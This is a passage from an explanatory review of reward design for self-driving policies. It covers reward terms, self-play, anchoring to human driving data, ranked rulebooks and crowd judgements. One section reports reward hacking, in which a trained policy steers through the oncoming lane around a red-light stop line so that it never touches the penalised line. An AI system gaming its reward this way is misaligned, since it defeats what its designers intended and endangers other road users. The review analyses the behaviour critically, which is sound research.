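| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −C | 0 to 1 |
| Each step with acceleration above 3 m/s² in any direction | −C | 0 to 0.01 |
| Each step, for position in the lane (if α is below 60°) | C × (−d + 0.05 / e^(d − 0.5)) | 0.000025 to 0.0025 |
| Each step, for direction | C × (min(cos α, 0) + 0.0025 × (1 − α/90°)) | 0.000025 to 0.025 |
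| Each step at 2.5 m/s or faster | 0.00025 × max(cos α, 0) | none |

For the tests, the researchers set every weight to its maximum. A crash at 10 m/s then loses the car 2 points, as much as it earns from eight waypoints, and a second of hard braking loses it 0.1. On those two terms alone, braking hard for a second raises the car's expected reward only if it cuts the chance of the crash by more than five percentage points.

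No reward term covers stop signs, giving way or letting pedestrians cross. The researchers deliberately left out stop signs because the map marks them with the same kind of line as yield signs, which are much more common in Tartu. They treated every such line as a yield line, so that the car would stop there only when it had to let someone pass.

Two small networks were trained, each with about a tenth of Gigaflow's parameters. The Transformer, the more closely studied of the two, was trained on 57 years of driving experience. On three sets of CARLA routes it scored between 17 and 29 out of 100, while Gigaflow scored between 92 and 99. It hit other vehicles and pedestrians about as rarely as Gigaflow did, but it ran far more red lights and stop signs and sometimes took the wrong road.

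The random weights produced different kinds of driver, though mostly at the reckless end. Cars with a very low penalty for hitting the edge of the road hit it more often, but raising the weight above 0.25 made no further difference. In 49% of collisions, at least one of the two cars had a collision weight below 0.1, although random pairing would put such a car in only about 19% of pairs. The other driver's weight mattered little, probably because a careful driver can't always avoid a reckless one.

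### Habits that nobody rewarded

Sisask and colleagues then tested which traffic rules the policy had learned anyway. It had learned to turn from the correct lane. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. It moved over early and gradually before most right turns, but only one to three seconds before the junction for left turns, which a driver behind might well consider cutting in.

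Its behaviour at stop signs was closer to human judgement than the violation count suggests. The researchers watched recordings of 117 violations on the CARLA routes:

- In 62% there was nobody at the junction, or nobody whose path mattered.
- In 24% the car did stop for another vehicle, but before or after the line.
- In 14% it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation.

In the largest group of violations, the car did what the researchers had wanted at a yield line, and many human drivers also roll through empty junctions. The last group consists of about 16 dangerous failures. These figures are shares of the violations, so they don't measure how often the car handled a stop sign correctly.

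The next experiment shows that the policy had not learned what stop lines were for. The researchers set up 63 scenes in which a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would collide if neither changed speed. There were no collisions, but the main-road car gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene, where the side-road car gave way only when its line was hidden.

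The cars evidently used something else, perhaps speed or distance, to settle who went first. That is enough in self-play, because any convention prevents collisions if both drivers share it, and copies of the same policy always do. The Pittsburgh Left works the same way. But human drivers on Tartu's main roads expect a side-road car to wait. Stopping for that car would surprise the drivers behind, and pulling out of a side road expecting main-road traffic to brake could cause a crash.

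The car did no better with pedestrians. It stopped in 39% of the 64 scenes where a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk. When the pedestrian was already walking, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, crossed in front of them in 15%, and passed behind them in 71%. Sisask and colleagues count passing behind as yielding, so by their measure the car yielded to 85% of walking pedestrians.

Many pedestrians would object to a car that passes just behind them at a crossing. The simulated pedestrians never flinched, slowed or turned back, so the policy could not learn in training that a close pass frightens people. It also had to infer from size and speed which objects were pedestrians, because the team's real sensors cannot distinguish them.

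### Around the end of the red line

The Transformer's behaviour at red lights was a clear case of reward hacking. The researchers examined 110 of its red-light violations on the CARLA routes and found that in about 84% of them, the light changed after the car had already crossed the line. The Tartu simulator, where the policy was trained, penalises a car only if it touches the line while the light is red. CARLA also penalises a car that has crossed the line but is not yet fully inside the junction.

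In the other 16%, about 18 cases, the car steered into the oncoming lane, went around the stop line and entered the junction on red. The simulator represents a traffic light as a coloured line across only the lane that enters the junction, so a car that goes around the line never touches it and gets no penalty for running the red light.

The reward penalises driving on the wrong side too lightly. If the direction term measures the angle against the oncoming lane, α is 180° and the car loses about 0.025 points per step, or a quarter of a point per second. A two-second detour then loses half a point, while crossing the line loses one point. Waiting for green would avoid both penalties, but discounting makes the next waypoint worth less the later the car reaches it.

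No human driver would need to be told that this is worse than running the light in the ordinary way. The designers wanted to discourage entering a junction on red, but they penalized touching a line, which usually accompanies it.

Gigaflow hardly ever ran red lights, which puzzled Sisask and colleagues because, as far as they could tell, its lights and penalties worked much like those in Tartu. The penalty for the detour is unlikely to explain the difference. Gigaflow's penalty for driving the wrong way grows with speed, and at 10 m/s it is about 0.28 points per second, nearly the same as in Tartu. Gigaflow's reward for reaching a goal was also four times as large, which if anything strengthens the incentive to take the detour.

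### Drivers it has never met

In the Tartu scenes, the policy drove among copies of itself. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) tests policies among unfamiliar drivers. Its May 2026 benchmark includes 1,000 difficult scenes from Waymo's recordings, with merges, blocked lanes and turns across traffic. The policy under test drives one car, and a different model drives the others. The benchmark does not include traffic lights or stop signs.

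One policy was trained with a simple reward that covered only reaching the goal, colliding and leaving the road. The table shows how often this policy caused a collision.

| Other drivers | Scenes with an at-fault collision |
|---|---|
| Copies of the policy | 0.5% |
| Self-play drivers with aggressive weights | 0.9% |
| Self-play drivers with normal weights | 3.4% |
| A simple car-following formula | 4.0% |
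| A model that imitates human driving | 4.6% |
| Self-play drivers with cautious weights | 5.9% |
| Human replay | 21.2% |

The last figure overstates the danger because replayed drivers do not react. In the other rows, where drivers do react, at-fault collisions rise about eightfold when the car-following formula replaces the copies. The policy also hit cautious drivers far more often than aggressive ones. It had learned to predict assertive driving like its own, so a car that hesitates may not be where the policy predicts.

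Adding reward terms did not help. Distelzweig and colleagues trained a second policy with nearly all of Gigaflow's terms, including comfort and lane position, but with fixed weights. Like the policy trained on the simple reward, it rarely hit copies of itself, but the gap between its performance in familiar and unfamiliar traffic was wider. Longer training did not close the gap for either policy. Both trained for 100 billion steps, a tenth as many as Gigaflow, so the experiment does not rule out an improvement at a larger scale.

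Richer rewards made the driving look somewhat more human. On a newer version of Waymo's realism test, policies trained with the full set of terms and random weights scored between 0.65 and 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the policy trained with the simple reward. That put them about level with the car-following formula, which mainly keeps a car at a distance from the vehicle ahead and scored 0.67. The imitation model scored 0.74 and the human recordings scored 0.80.

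The settings meant to make drivers cautious did not always reduce collisions either. The cautious drivers had the same collision penalty as the normal ones, a higher comfort penalty and a much lower speed limit for passing their goals. Among car-following traffic, they collided slightly more often than the normal drivers. Distelzweig and colleagues think hesitating in dense traffic provoked some of the collisions. An interviewee in Doubek and colleagues' study made a similar point about slow drivers.

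Distelzweig and colleagues credit Gigaflow's random weights with narrowing the gap by exposing the policy to many kinds of driver. They add that the method takes an enormous amount of training, and that designers still have to find the right ranges for the weights, though not their exact values.

### More training or more terms

Sisask and colleagues propose fixing their car's failures by training larger networks for longer and by teaching the traffic code explicitly. Gigaflow's results seem to support the first remedy. It had about 170 times as much driving experience as the Tartu Transformer, and it ran almost no stop signs on the CARLA routes. But it had also trained on CARLA's maps, and it may have been penalized for running stop signs. The paper's main text lists such a penalty, while the appendix mentions only red lights. If the penalty existed, Gigaflow's record is evidence for adding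 reward terms. If not, the policy may have learned from larger-scale training to stop at signs that didn't affect its reward.

Scale is a less promising way to teach priority. With more training, the policy might use the stop line to settle who goes first, since a shared signal helps two drivers coordinate. But "the car behind the line goes first" would work as well as the real rule among copies of the policy, and the Tartu reward favors neither. For red lights, a more capable learner might just get better at finding the end of the line.

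Explicit reward terms can at least encourage roughly the right behavior. Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026), in *TerraZero*, describe a later self-play system from the company Applied Intuition whose simulator requires a car at a stop sign to stay below a set speed for a certain time. The simulator also adds rule-based drivers, construction zones and jaywalking pedestrians, so the policy encounters more than copies of itself. TerraZero scored 94.2 on nuPlan, just ahead of Gigaflow, and 70.9 on a harder set of unusual scenes, where the best earlier planner had scored 63.7. The researchers credit the gain on the unusual scenes to the more varied traffic. The scores are weak evidence about the traffic-rule terms because nuPlan ignores red lights. The stop-sign term also checks only that the car has stopped, not that it then yields to others.

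The terms that Sisask and colleagues suggest would need exceptions of their own. They propose a penalty for driving past a pedestrian who is waiting to cross, which would require distinguishing them from someone waiting for a bus. They also propose a penalty for driving through a junction on red. That would deter cars from going through in the oncoming lane, but it could also penalise a car that entered on green and got stuck behind a queue.

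Sisask and colleagues write that they "have yet to come up with a general algorithm" for deciding whether a car yielded at a stop line. A driver on a side road may ease off 50 metres early, let the other car pass and join the main road without ever stopping. Another may stop exactly at the line and then pull out so late that the other car has to brake. Most people would say that only the first driver gave way. To agree, a formula would have to estimate what the car on the main road would have done if the side road had been empty, which raises the same choice of baseline that Sun and colleagues faced with courtesy. For behaviour like this, Sisask and colleagues suggest combining self-play with human driving data, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) did in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

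## A minimal reward combined with thirty minutes of human driving

Two months before the Tartu report, a team led from New York University combined self-play with recordings of human drivers. The reward in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* has three values: +1 for coming within two metres of the destination, −1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and 0 for everything else. This is the reward under which one crash cancels out one successful trip, and it is much simpler than Gigaflow's long list of tuned terms. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues kept it simple so that any human-like habits would have to come from the recordings.

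### What a reward for safe arrival leaves open

Many ways of driving satisfy such a reward, including some that would look strange to people. A car could earn the full reward by reaching its destination in reverse or on the wrong side of the road. Self-play does not rule this out because, as in the Tartu scenes, any convention works if all the copies share it.

In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018) trained ten simulated drivers on a small grid. Drivers gained 1 point for each goal they reached and lost 5 for hitting one another. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to keep left and others to keep right, and both kinds scored well. When a driver was moved from one kind of group to the other, it did badly.

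The researchers then trained new drivers with 20 observations of the group they were about to join, each a situation and what a member had done in it. That was enough to steer self-play to the right side of the road, although it was far too little to learn driving by imitation. Self-play supplied the skill, and the observations only had to pick out one of the conventions that work. (The drivers at first tended to learn never to move, so the researchers phased in the collision penalty over the first half of training. This is one of the two remedies that Knox and colleagues suggested but did not test.)

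Other conventions, such as how closely to pass another car, are matters of degree. Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, point out that copies of one policy can rely on each other's reactions, so they may pass much closer than people find comfortable. Their study also used thirty minutes of human driving. Adding this data cut collisions among replayed human drivers in new scenes from 27% to 15%, which is still far too many. Training for 140 million steps took five days in their simulator. The 2026 study used a simulator nearly 200 times as fast and trained for 20 billion steps, about 63 years of driving, in 15 hours on a single consumer graphics card.

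### A frozen imitator

In the first of the method's two stages, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train a network on 200 nine-second recordings from Waymo's public dataset. They used only the movements of the recording vehicle, which an expert driver was steering by hand. For any situation, the network gives a probability for each small movement the driver might make in the next tenth of a second. This network, called the anchor, drives badly. In replayed traffic, it reached its destination without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of scenes.

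The researchers then froze the anchor and trained a new policy from scratch in self-play, minimising this loss:

loss = L + λ × D, where D = Σ τ(a) × ln(τ(a) / π(a))

L is the usual reinforcement-learning loss, which pushes the policy towards higher returns. τ(a) and π(a) are the probabilities that the anchor and the new policy give to movement a, and λ is 0.075. D measures how far the car's choices depart from the anchor's, averaged over the situations the car gets into during practice. Wang and colleagues used the same D to measure how far a car changes what another driver is likely to do.

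Suppose the anchor yields 90% of the time at some merge and goes first 10% of the time. A policy with the same odds has a D of 0. A policy with the odds reversed has a D of 1.76, which adds 0.13 to the loss, so training will keep the reversed odds only if going first earns enough extra reward. When two ways of driving earn the same reward, even a small penalty is enough to favor the one closer to the anchor. Where the anchor would drift off the road, the reward can outweigh the penalty for deviating from it. This would explain how training can produce a good driver even when the anchor imitates humans poorly, though Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues say they do not fully understand how the correction works.

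The penalty is part of the training loss and doesn't change the reward, so Knox and colleagues' checks on the reward formula would give the same results with or without the human data. The designer also has only one number to set, λ. Raising it makes the car behave more like the anchor in every respect, so the designer cannot make the car more courteous without also giving it more of the drivers' other habits.

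### Ten thousand new scenes

The researchers tested the policies by human replay in 10,000 scenes held out from training. They compared the policies with SMART, a leading model of human driving that learns by imitation.

| Training | Human driving | At-fault collisions | All collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 2.1% | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 10 minutes | 1.4% | 3.9% | 1.4% |
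| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 0.7% | 2.0% | 1.4% |
| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.6% | 1.2% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.4% | 1.1% |
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% | 17.9% | 16.8% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Thirty minutes of human driving data cut the at-fault collision rate by two-thirds, to less than half the rate of a model trained on 2,500 times as much data. Adding more human driving data made little difference to the at-fault collision rate.

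Departures from the road more than doubled. Some of these may come from errors in the map and the recordings. When the researchers replayed the human drives, 0.8% registered as leaving the road, and 1.2% did after the drives were rounded to the movements the simulator allows. A car that learns to keep close to human paths may reproduce these errors.

The at-fault figure also counts a collision only if the other vehicle was in front and the car was moving towards it, so a car that brakes for no reason and is hit from behind is not at fault. Collisions excluded by this rule rose from 0.6% to 1.3% with thirty minutes of data. Some of them should not be blamed on the car, since a replayed driver cannot brake for someone who yields. If collisions and departures from the road rarely happened together, adding all of both gives about 3.3% of scenes without human data and 3.4% with thirty minutes.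 By this estimate, thirty minutes of data changed the kind of failure more than the number, and the total falls clearly only with three hours or more.

The remaining crashes were milder. The researchers estimated how much each at-fault crash changed the car's velocity, a standard predictor of injury. Without human data, about 50 of 213 crashes exceeded 24 km/h, above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially. With an anchor, about 1 of 62 did, and the worst crash fell from 53 km/h to 26 km/h. The paper also reports a modest fall in the average velocity change, from 2.10 to 1.78 m/s. But its own breakdown implies an average of at least 2.5 m/s without human data, so the two sets of figures cannot both be right, and the real fall may be larger.

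### Haste and arriving in good time

The clearest change was in pace. The car finished a scene in an average of 38 steps, or 3.8 seconds, without human data and 64 steps with the anchor. The human drivers took up to about 90 steps, because the destination is where the recorded vehicle was last seen, usually at or near the end of a nine-second recording. The anchor also reduced the average distance between the car and the human's position at the same moment, from 13.3 to 5.6 metres along the route and from 2.4 to 1.3 metres sideways. In the researchers' videos, the car without human data drives very fast and swerves around the replayed traffic.

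Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues attribute the haste to discounting. A person driving to an appointment wants to be on time but gains little by being early, while a policy that maximises discounted reward gains from every step it saves. With their settings (γ = 0.99 and ten steps a second), the point for arriving is worth 0.68 after 38 steps, 0.53 after 64 and 0.40 after 90. Suppose one car drives at the human pace and never crashes, while another rushes and either arrives or crashes after 38 steps. The rushing car has the higher expected return if it crashes less than about one time in five.

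Setting γ to 1 would remove the incentive to hurry, but arriving after nine seconds would then earn no more reward than arriving just before the simulator's 15-second limit. A good arrival time depends on the traffic and the passenger's plans, so it is as hard to specify as courtesy. The anchor partly avoids this problem by copying human speeds, but the anchored car still arrives well ahead of many of the people it learned from.

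### What the realism score measures

For evidence that the anchored car drives more like a person, the paper relies partly on the realism score from the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a test that also appeared in the work on Gigaflow. The software simulates each scene 32 times and collects nine features of the driving, such as speed, acceleration and distance to the nearest object. For each feature it builds a histogram of the simulated values, then looks up the probability p of what the recorded driver actually did at each moment:

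score for one feature = e^(average of ln p)

The overall score is a weighted average of the nine. Collisions and departures from the road have a quarter of the weight each.

Self-play alone scored 0.680. Adding thirty minutes of human driving data raised the score to 0.725, and more data did not raise it further. The imitation model scored 0.755 despite colliding more than twice as often.

The study's first author, Cornelisse, had already criticised the measure in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*. On a cleaned set of scenes, the human recordings score 0.820 and a random policy scores 0.454. In a sample of 5,000 scenes from the full dataset, 4.2% of the recorded trajectories contained a collision and 16.3% left the road, nearly all because of labelling errors. When Cornelisse copied the recordings exactly but removed these events, the score was only 0.72, which would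 have ranked 35th of 36 on the challenge's leaderboard. The anchored car scores about as well as this near-exact copy of human driving, though the two scores come from different samples.

The score also depends little on how severe a failure is. One collision in each of the 32 simulations lowered a perfect copy's score from 0.82 to 0.57, while a collision at every step of a single simulation hardly changed it. The gap of 0.03 between the anchored car and the imitation model is therefore weak evidence about which one people would find more human. The rise from 0.680 is more convincing because the measured speeds and paths also moved closer to the human ones.

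### SPACeR and a larger anchor

Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, had anchored self-play to far more human driving. Their anchor is a version of SMART trained on all 500,000 scenes in Waymo's training set. It sees every road user in the scene at once, while the policy in training sees only what is near its own car. The anchor enters the training twice. At each step the car earns a bonus for choosing a movement the anchor considers likely, and the loss contains a penalty like the one above with the two sets of probabilities swapped:

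D = Σ π(a) × ln(π(a) / τ(a))

The swap changes which departures matter. In the merge where the anchor yields 90% of the time, the two penalties compare as follows.

| How often the policy yields | D in the thirty-minute study | D in SPACeR |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| 10% | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| 99.9% | 0.37 | 0.10 |

In the thirty-minute study, the penalty is as heavy for a car that almost always yields as for one that yields half the time, because people sometimes don't yield and the first car has almost stopped doing that. SPACeR penalises a car much less for settling on the most common human choice.

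Most of the gain in realism came from the penalty. Self-play with the task reward alone had a realism score of 0.70. Adding the bonus lowered it to 0.69, and adding the penalty instead raised it to 0.73. Chang and colleagues suggest that the bonus fails because people drive in many different ways, so rewarding likely movements makes the car repeat the most likely ones. Removing the reward for reaching the goal, which had encouraged cars to accelerate unnaturally, raised the score to 0.74, and the anchor was enough to keep the cars moving. Doing without a goal reward suits SPACeR's purpose, which is to supply realistic traffic for testing other cars, but a car with a passenger still has to reach a particular address.

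The anchor did not need to be very good. A policy trained with a small anchor that scored only 0.64 still reached 0.73, about the same as with larger anchors. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues likewise found that their cars far outperformed the anchors. They object that the pedestrians and cyclists in SPACeR's main experiments followed their recorded movements throughout training, so some of the policy's human-likeness may have come from training alongside them. In their own study, the policy controlled every road user.

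The thirty minutes covers only the driving that the anchor copied. The practice scenes took their roads, starting positions and destinations from up to 50,000 recordings totaling 125 hours. The researchers argue that this information is much cheaper to collect than demonstrations. With only ten such scenes and the same anchor, the at-fault collision rate was 14% instead of 0.7%. Wu and colleagues, by contrast, trained TerraZero without any recorded human driving.

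### How compatible with people?

No people drove alongside these cars, and Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues describe the replayed drivers as stand-ins, leaving open how well the results would carry over to the road. One of their experiments shows the weakness of using replayed drivers. Cars that trained alone among replayed traffic had at-fault rates of 0.2% to 0.3% in that traffic, lower than any anchored car, but did worse than the anchored cars when they met copies of themselves. A car can evidently do well in a replay by learning to dodge vehicles that never respond, which is a different skill from working out with another driver who goes first.

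The traffic used in testing can also change how driving systems rank. Chang and colleagues scored 38 driving policies and planners in replayed traffic, in traffic driven by an imitation model and in traffic driven by SPACeR. The SPACeR scores agreed less with the replay scores than the imitation-model scores did, particularly on collisions. The researchers take this as a sign that SPACeR traffic reacts more realistically, though the disagreement alone doesn't establish which traffic is more realistic.

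The thirty-minute study also included ten runs of each of the 200 test scenes in which the recorded paths crossed most often. The surrounding traffic was either human replay or reactive traffic driven by a car-following formula. These are the at-fault rates.

| Training | Human driving | Human replay | Car-following formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play only | None | 4.9% | 3.8% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 minutes | 2.6% | 2.8% |
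| Self-play with anchor | 3 hours | 2.8% | 3.6% |
| Self-play with anchor | 30 hours | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 2.7% | Not tested |

The anchored cars' lead over the imitation model has shrunk, although the paper says that they keep their lead by the same margins as before. Their rate was less than half the imitation model's and is now 2.6% against 2.7%, a difference well within the margin of error. Among traffic that reacts, thirty minutes of data removed only about a quarter of the at-fault collisions, and three hours removed hardly any. The researchers attribute some of the failures to replayed cars that cut in too abruptly for anyone to avoid. They add that nine-second scenes contain few difficult encounters, so the cars had little chance to practise them.

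The evidence for considerate driving is even weaker. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues report that the anchored cars keep longer following distances, avoid cutting in and yield at junctions. They base this on watching videos, and report no counts of these behaviors or ratings from anyone outside the team. Cars that drive more slowly would also tend to leave more room, so the slower pace may explain part of what looks like consideration.

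Two hundred short clips can also teach only the habits they contain. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) adapts a policy to an unfamiliar city by self-play on that city's maps, without recordings of local drivers. A map can show the direction of each lane but not a custom such as the Pittsburgh Left. Lerer and Peysakhovich's grid results suggest that a few examples might be enough to teach the custom, but someone would have to know it existed and make sure the recordings included it.

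## Ranked rules tested against crowd judgements

A vehicle can learn habits that nobody has described from thirty minutes of human driving, but a designer cannot then adjust one habit without changing the others. With rulebooks, designers instead write each standard as a separate rule, then rank the rules rather than weighting them. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) introduced the method in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* and used it on the self-driving cars of their company, nuTonomy.

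### Violations and ranks

A rule assigns a number to every possible drive. The number is zero if the drive fully complies, and it rises with the severity of the violation. For a speed limit, the number might be the seconds spent above 45 km/h. For harm to people, it might be the kinetic energy that a collision transfers to human bodies. Censi and colleagues advise against yes-or-no rules because a car will sometimes have to break a rule, and should then break it as little as possible.

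Drive A is at least as good as drive B if, for every rule that A breaks more badly, there is a higher-ranked rule that A breaks less badly. When every rule has its own rank, this is a lexicographic order, which works like alphabetical order in that a rule matters only if the two drives tie on every higher-ranked rule.

In one of the paper's examples, a car finds an obstacle in its lane and has four possible trajectories.

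| Trajectory | Blocked | Crosses the lane boundary | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| b | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| c | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| d | No | Yes | No | Longest |

Avoiding a blockage ranks highest and path length ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance are in between, with neither ranked above the other. Trajectory a is therefore the worst, and c ranks above d because c is shorter. The rulebook does not rank b against c, because b is better on lane keeping and c is better on clearance.

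Designers can settle this by ranking one rule above the other. If lane keeping ranks above clearance, the order from best to worst is b, c, d, a. If clearance ranks higher, it is c, d, b, a. The team tried both rulebooks in nuTonomy's planner. With lane keeping ranked higher, the car stayed in its lane and passed close to a stationary vehicle, while with clearance ranked higher, it crossed the line to leave more room.

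Ranking two rules is easier than choosing a weight, but the ranking then applies to every obstacle and every distance. Many drivers would put a wheel over the line to give a cyclist another half-metre, but would not drive in the other lane for ten seconds to gain a centimetre.

In another test, changing one priority changed the car's response. The planner was given two fictitious vehicles that appeared 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. One was driving the wrong way in the car's own lane, and the other was in the oncoming lane. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the oncoming lane, because the longer path gave it more room to slow down. When avoiding at-fault collisions ranked above avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be faster but not its fault.

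Censi and colleagues had about 15 rules in their production software and estimated that they would need about 200 to cover Massachusetts or Singapore fully, including one against scaring farm animals. They thought everything ranked below human safety was open to debate, and that regulators should set the priorities on safety and liability after public discussion.

### Why weights cannot reproduce a strict ranking

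Suppose clearance ranks above lane keeping. Drive A stays in its lane but passes an obstacle with c metres less than the required clearance. Drive B leaves full clearance but spends t seconds over the line. The ranking puts B first for any positive c and t. A weighted sum gives A a penalty of w × c and B a penalty of t, so it puts B first only if w is greater than t/c.

| Clearance A lacks | Time B spends over the line | Weight needed on clearance |
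|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 2 s | More than 4 |
| 1 cm | 2 s | More than 200 |
| 1 mm | 10 s | More than 10,000 |

The shortfall can be as small as one likes, so no fixed weight is large enough for every case.

Penlington, Zanardi and colleagues (2024) note in *Lexicographic Descent* that no function that gives each drive a single number can reproduce this order when both violations vary continuously. For any shortfall c, such a function would have to give different scores to a drive that spends no time over the line and one that spends a second there, which leaves a gap between the two scores. The gaps for different values of c cannot overlap, because every drive with a smaller shortfall must score better than every drive with a larger one. Each gap would therefore contain a fraction that no other gap contains, which is impossible because there are more possible values of c than there are fractions.

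Penlington and colleagues instead steadily increase the relative weights on the higher-ranked rules while the software searches for a trajectory. The weighted sum eventually puts any given pair of drives in the right order, but how long that takes depends on the pair.

Fixed weights work if each rule counts only as kept or broken. *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (Veer, Leung and colleagues, 2022) uses weights that roughly double with each rank. With three rules, keeping the first, second and third earns about 8.1, 4.0 and 2.0 points, so a drive that keeps only the top rule beats one that keeps the other two. The formula also adds the average margin by which each drive keeps or breaks the rules, to separate drives that keep the same ones.

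This tie-break loses part of the ranking of the rules. Suppose two drives both end in a collision but obey the other rules. The gentler crash has a margin of −0.3 for collisions and 0.1 for comfort, and the harder crash has −0.5 and 0.6. The harder crash scores higher because its average is better. A rulebook that measured the severity of collisions would rank the gentler crash first.

### Sixty-five drivers compare videos

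*The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people rank drives in this way. The researchers, mostly from the driverless-car company Motional, made videos of 576 drives through 92 simulated traffic scenarios. On the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, 65 people who reported having driven more than 20,000 miles in North America watched pairs of drives through the same scenario and picked the more reasonable one. They made 40,560 judgements on 1,682 pairs, or about 24 per pair.

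Specialists had already written 14 rules and ranked them without seeing the data. Collisions with pedestrians and other vulnerable road users ranked highest, followed by collisions with vehicles. The rulebook could compare all but 118 of the pairs, and it matched the crowd's preference in 78.9% of those it could compare. For the other 118, the researchers added a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions learned from the data.

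The researchers also trained several models to predict the crowd's choices from the same 14 violation scores. These included logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum, and a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. The table shows how often each method matched the crowd.

| Method | All pairs | Crowd split 60–40 or closer | More than 90% of the crowd agreed |
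|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 82.3% | 60.9% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 54.3% | 90.4% |
| Rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 57.4% | 86.8% |
| Decision tree alone | 76.4% | 56.5% | 86.4% |

The weighted sum and the ranking performed almost equally well overall, although only the weighted sum was fitted to the crowd's judgements. They made different mistakes, however. In one pair of videos, the car hit a pedestrian in one and a vehicle in the other. Of 34 people, 29 judged hitting the vehicle more reasonable, and the rulebook gave the same result. Logistic regression and the random forest both rated hitting the pedestrian as more reasonable. In overall accuracy, this error counts no more than a mistake about lane position.

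The rulebook's ranking didn't match people's judgements when a small violation of a higher rule prevented a large violation of a lower one. In one pair of videos, the car either passed much too close to a vehicle on its right or strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The specialists had ranked staying on the correct side of the road above clearance, so the close pass ranked higher, but all 14 people who judged the pair chose the other video. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring violations of a higher rule that fall below a threshold learned from data.

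Other errors came from the rules. The required distance from pedestrians beside the road was apparently too large, because all 14 people who judged one pair of drives preferred the one that broke this rule to the one that changed lanes to obey it. The rules also omitted giving way at crosswalks. The crowd's choices revealed these faults without anyone having to explain their standards.

### What human disagreement limits

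People often disagreed with one another too. The median participant matched the crowd's overall preference on 84.1% of pairs. The rulebook with the decision tree agreed with the crowd less often than about three-quarters of the participants did, although Helou and colleagues call the performance of their learned models comparable to that of human annotators.

The highest score a model can reach also depends on whether it has to predict individual answers or the crowd's overall preference. If 60% of people prefer one drive, a model can match at most 60% of the individual answers. Across the dataset, this limit is about 83%, a rough estimate based on the published bands of agreement. But the study scored its models against the crowd's overall preference, so a model that always picked the more popular drive would score close to 100%.

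Disagreement among the crowd still makes some errors hard to avoid. The crowd split 60–40 or closer on 180 of the pairs, and where the split was almost even, another 24 people might have reversed the result. Disagreement does not explain the errors on pairs where more than 90% agreed, which make up roughly a quarter of the rulebook's errors. Some of the disagreement may have come from the videos, which did not always show clearly whether there had been a collision. The researchers add that viewers find speed and comfort difficult to judge from a simulation.

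### One ranking or one for each scenario

Chang, Beyazit and colleagues reused these judgements in *ScenicRules*, a benchmark published in February 2026. They wrote 19 rules, sorted them into groups and ranked the groups. Rules on immediate safety came first, followed by rules on road layout, such as staying on the correct side. They left out progress and comfort for this test because of limitations in the data.

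This rulebook matched the crowd on 80.9% of pairs, and on 81.8% after the researchers tuned thresholds such as the required clearance. They attribute much of the remaining disagreement, about 20%, to differences between people, citing the median of 84%. But that figure describes a typical person, so it doesn't rule out a better rulebook that matches the crowd more often.

Fitting a separate ranking to each scenario raised agreement to 86.0%, even though immediate safety always ranked first. In one scenario, several pedestrians came close to the car. The standard ranking favoured changing lanes to give them more room, but most people preferred the car to hold its course, so the fitted ranking put predictability above clearance. Chang, Beyazit and colleagues think people were more tolerant because the pedestrians had caused the close pass.

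If so, the ranking may not need to change. A clearance rule that counted only gaps the car itself had closed could give the right answer under the standard ranking, much as Censi and colleagues separated at-fault collisions from others. When a standard seems to depend on context, its rules may be missing something. But someone has to notice what is missing, and a designer who adds an exception for every scene will end up with a rulebook as hard to check as a learned model.

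The gain from fitting is also uncertain. With safety fixed at the top, the other four groups can be arranged in 24 ways, and each scenario has only about 18 pairs on average. Picking the best arrangement would improve the match somewhat even if context made no difference, and the paper reports no test of the fitted rankings on new pairs. The result is more informative about the limits of ranking, because the researchers tried every arrangement and even using the best one for each scenario matched the crowd on no more than 86% of pairs overall. Matching more pairs would require different rules, different thresholds or a less strict ranking.

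Small changes in a rule's wording mattered about as much as the choice of model. The original rule required the whole car to stay on the correct side of the road. Requiring only the car's centre to stay there changed the preferred drive in 69 pairs and lowered agreement from 81.0% to 79.0%.

### Training on ranked objectives

The crowd judged completed drives, but a car in traffic must choose between risks. If avoiding collisions strictly outranks progress, even the smallest reduction in the chance of a crash outweighs any delay. A parked car is almost always less likely to crash than a moving one, so the best policy under this ranking is never to set out. Many of the rewards that Knox and colleagues audited had the opposite flaw and penalized crashes far too lightly.

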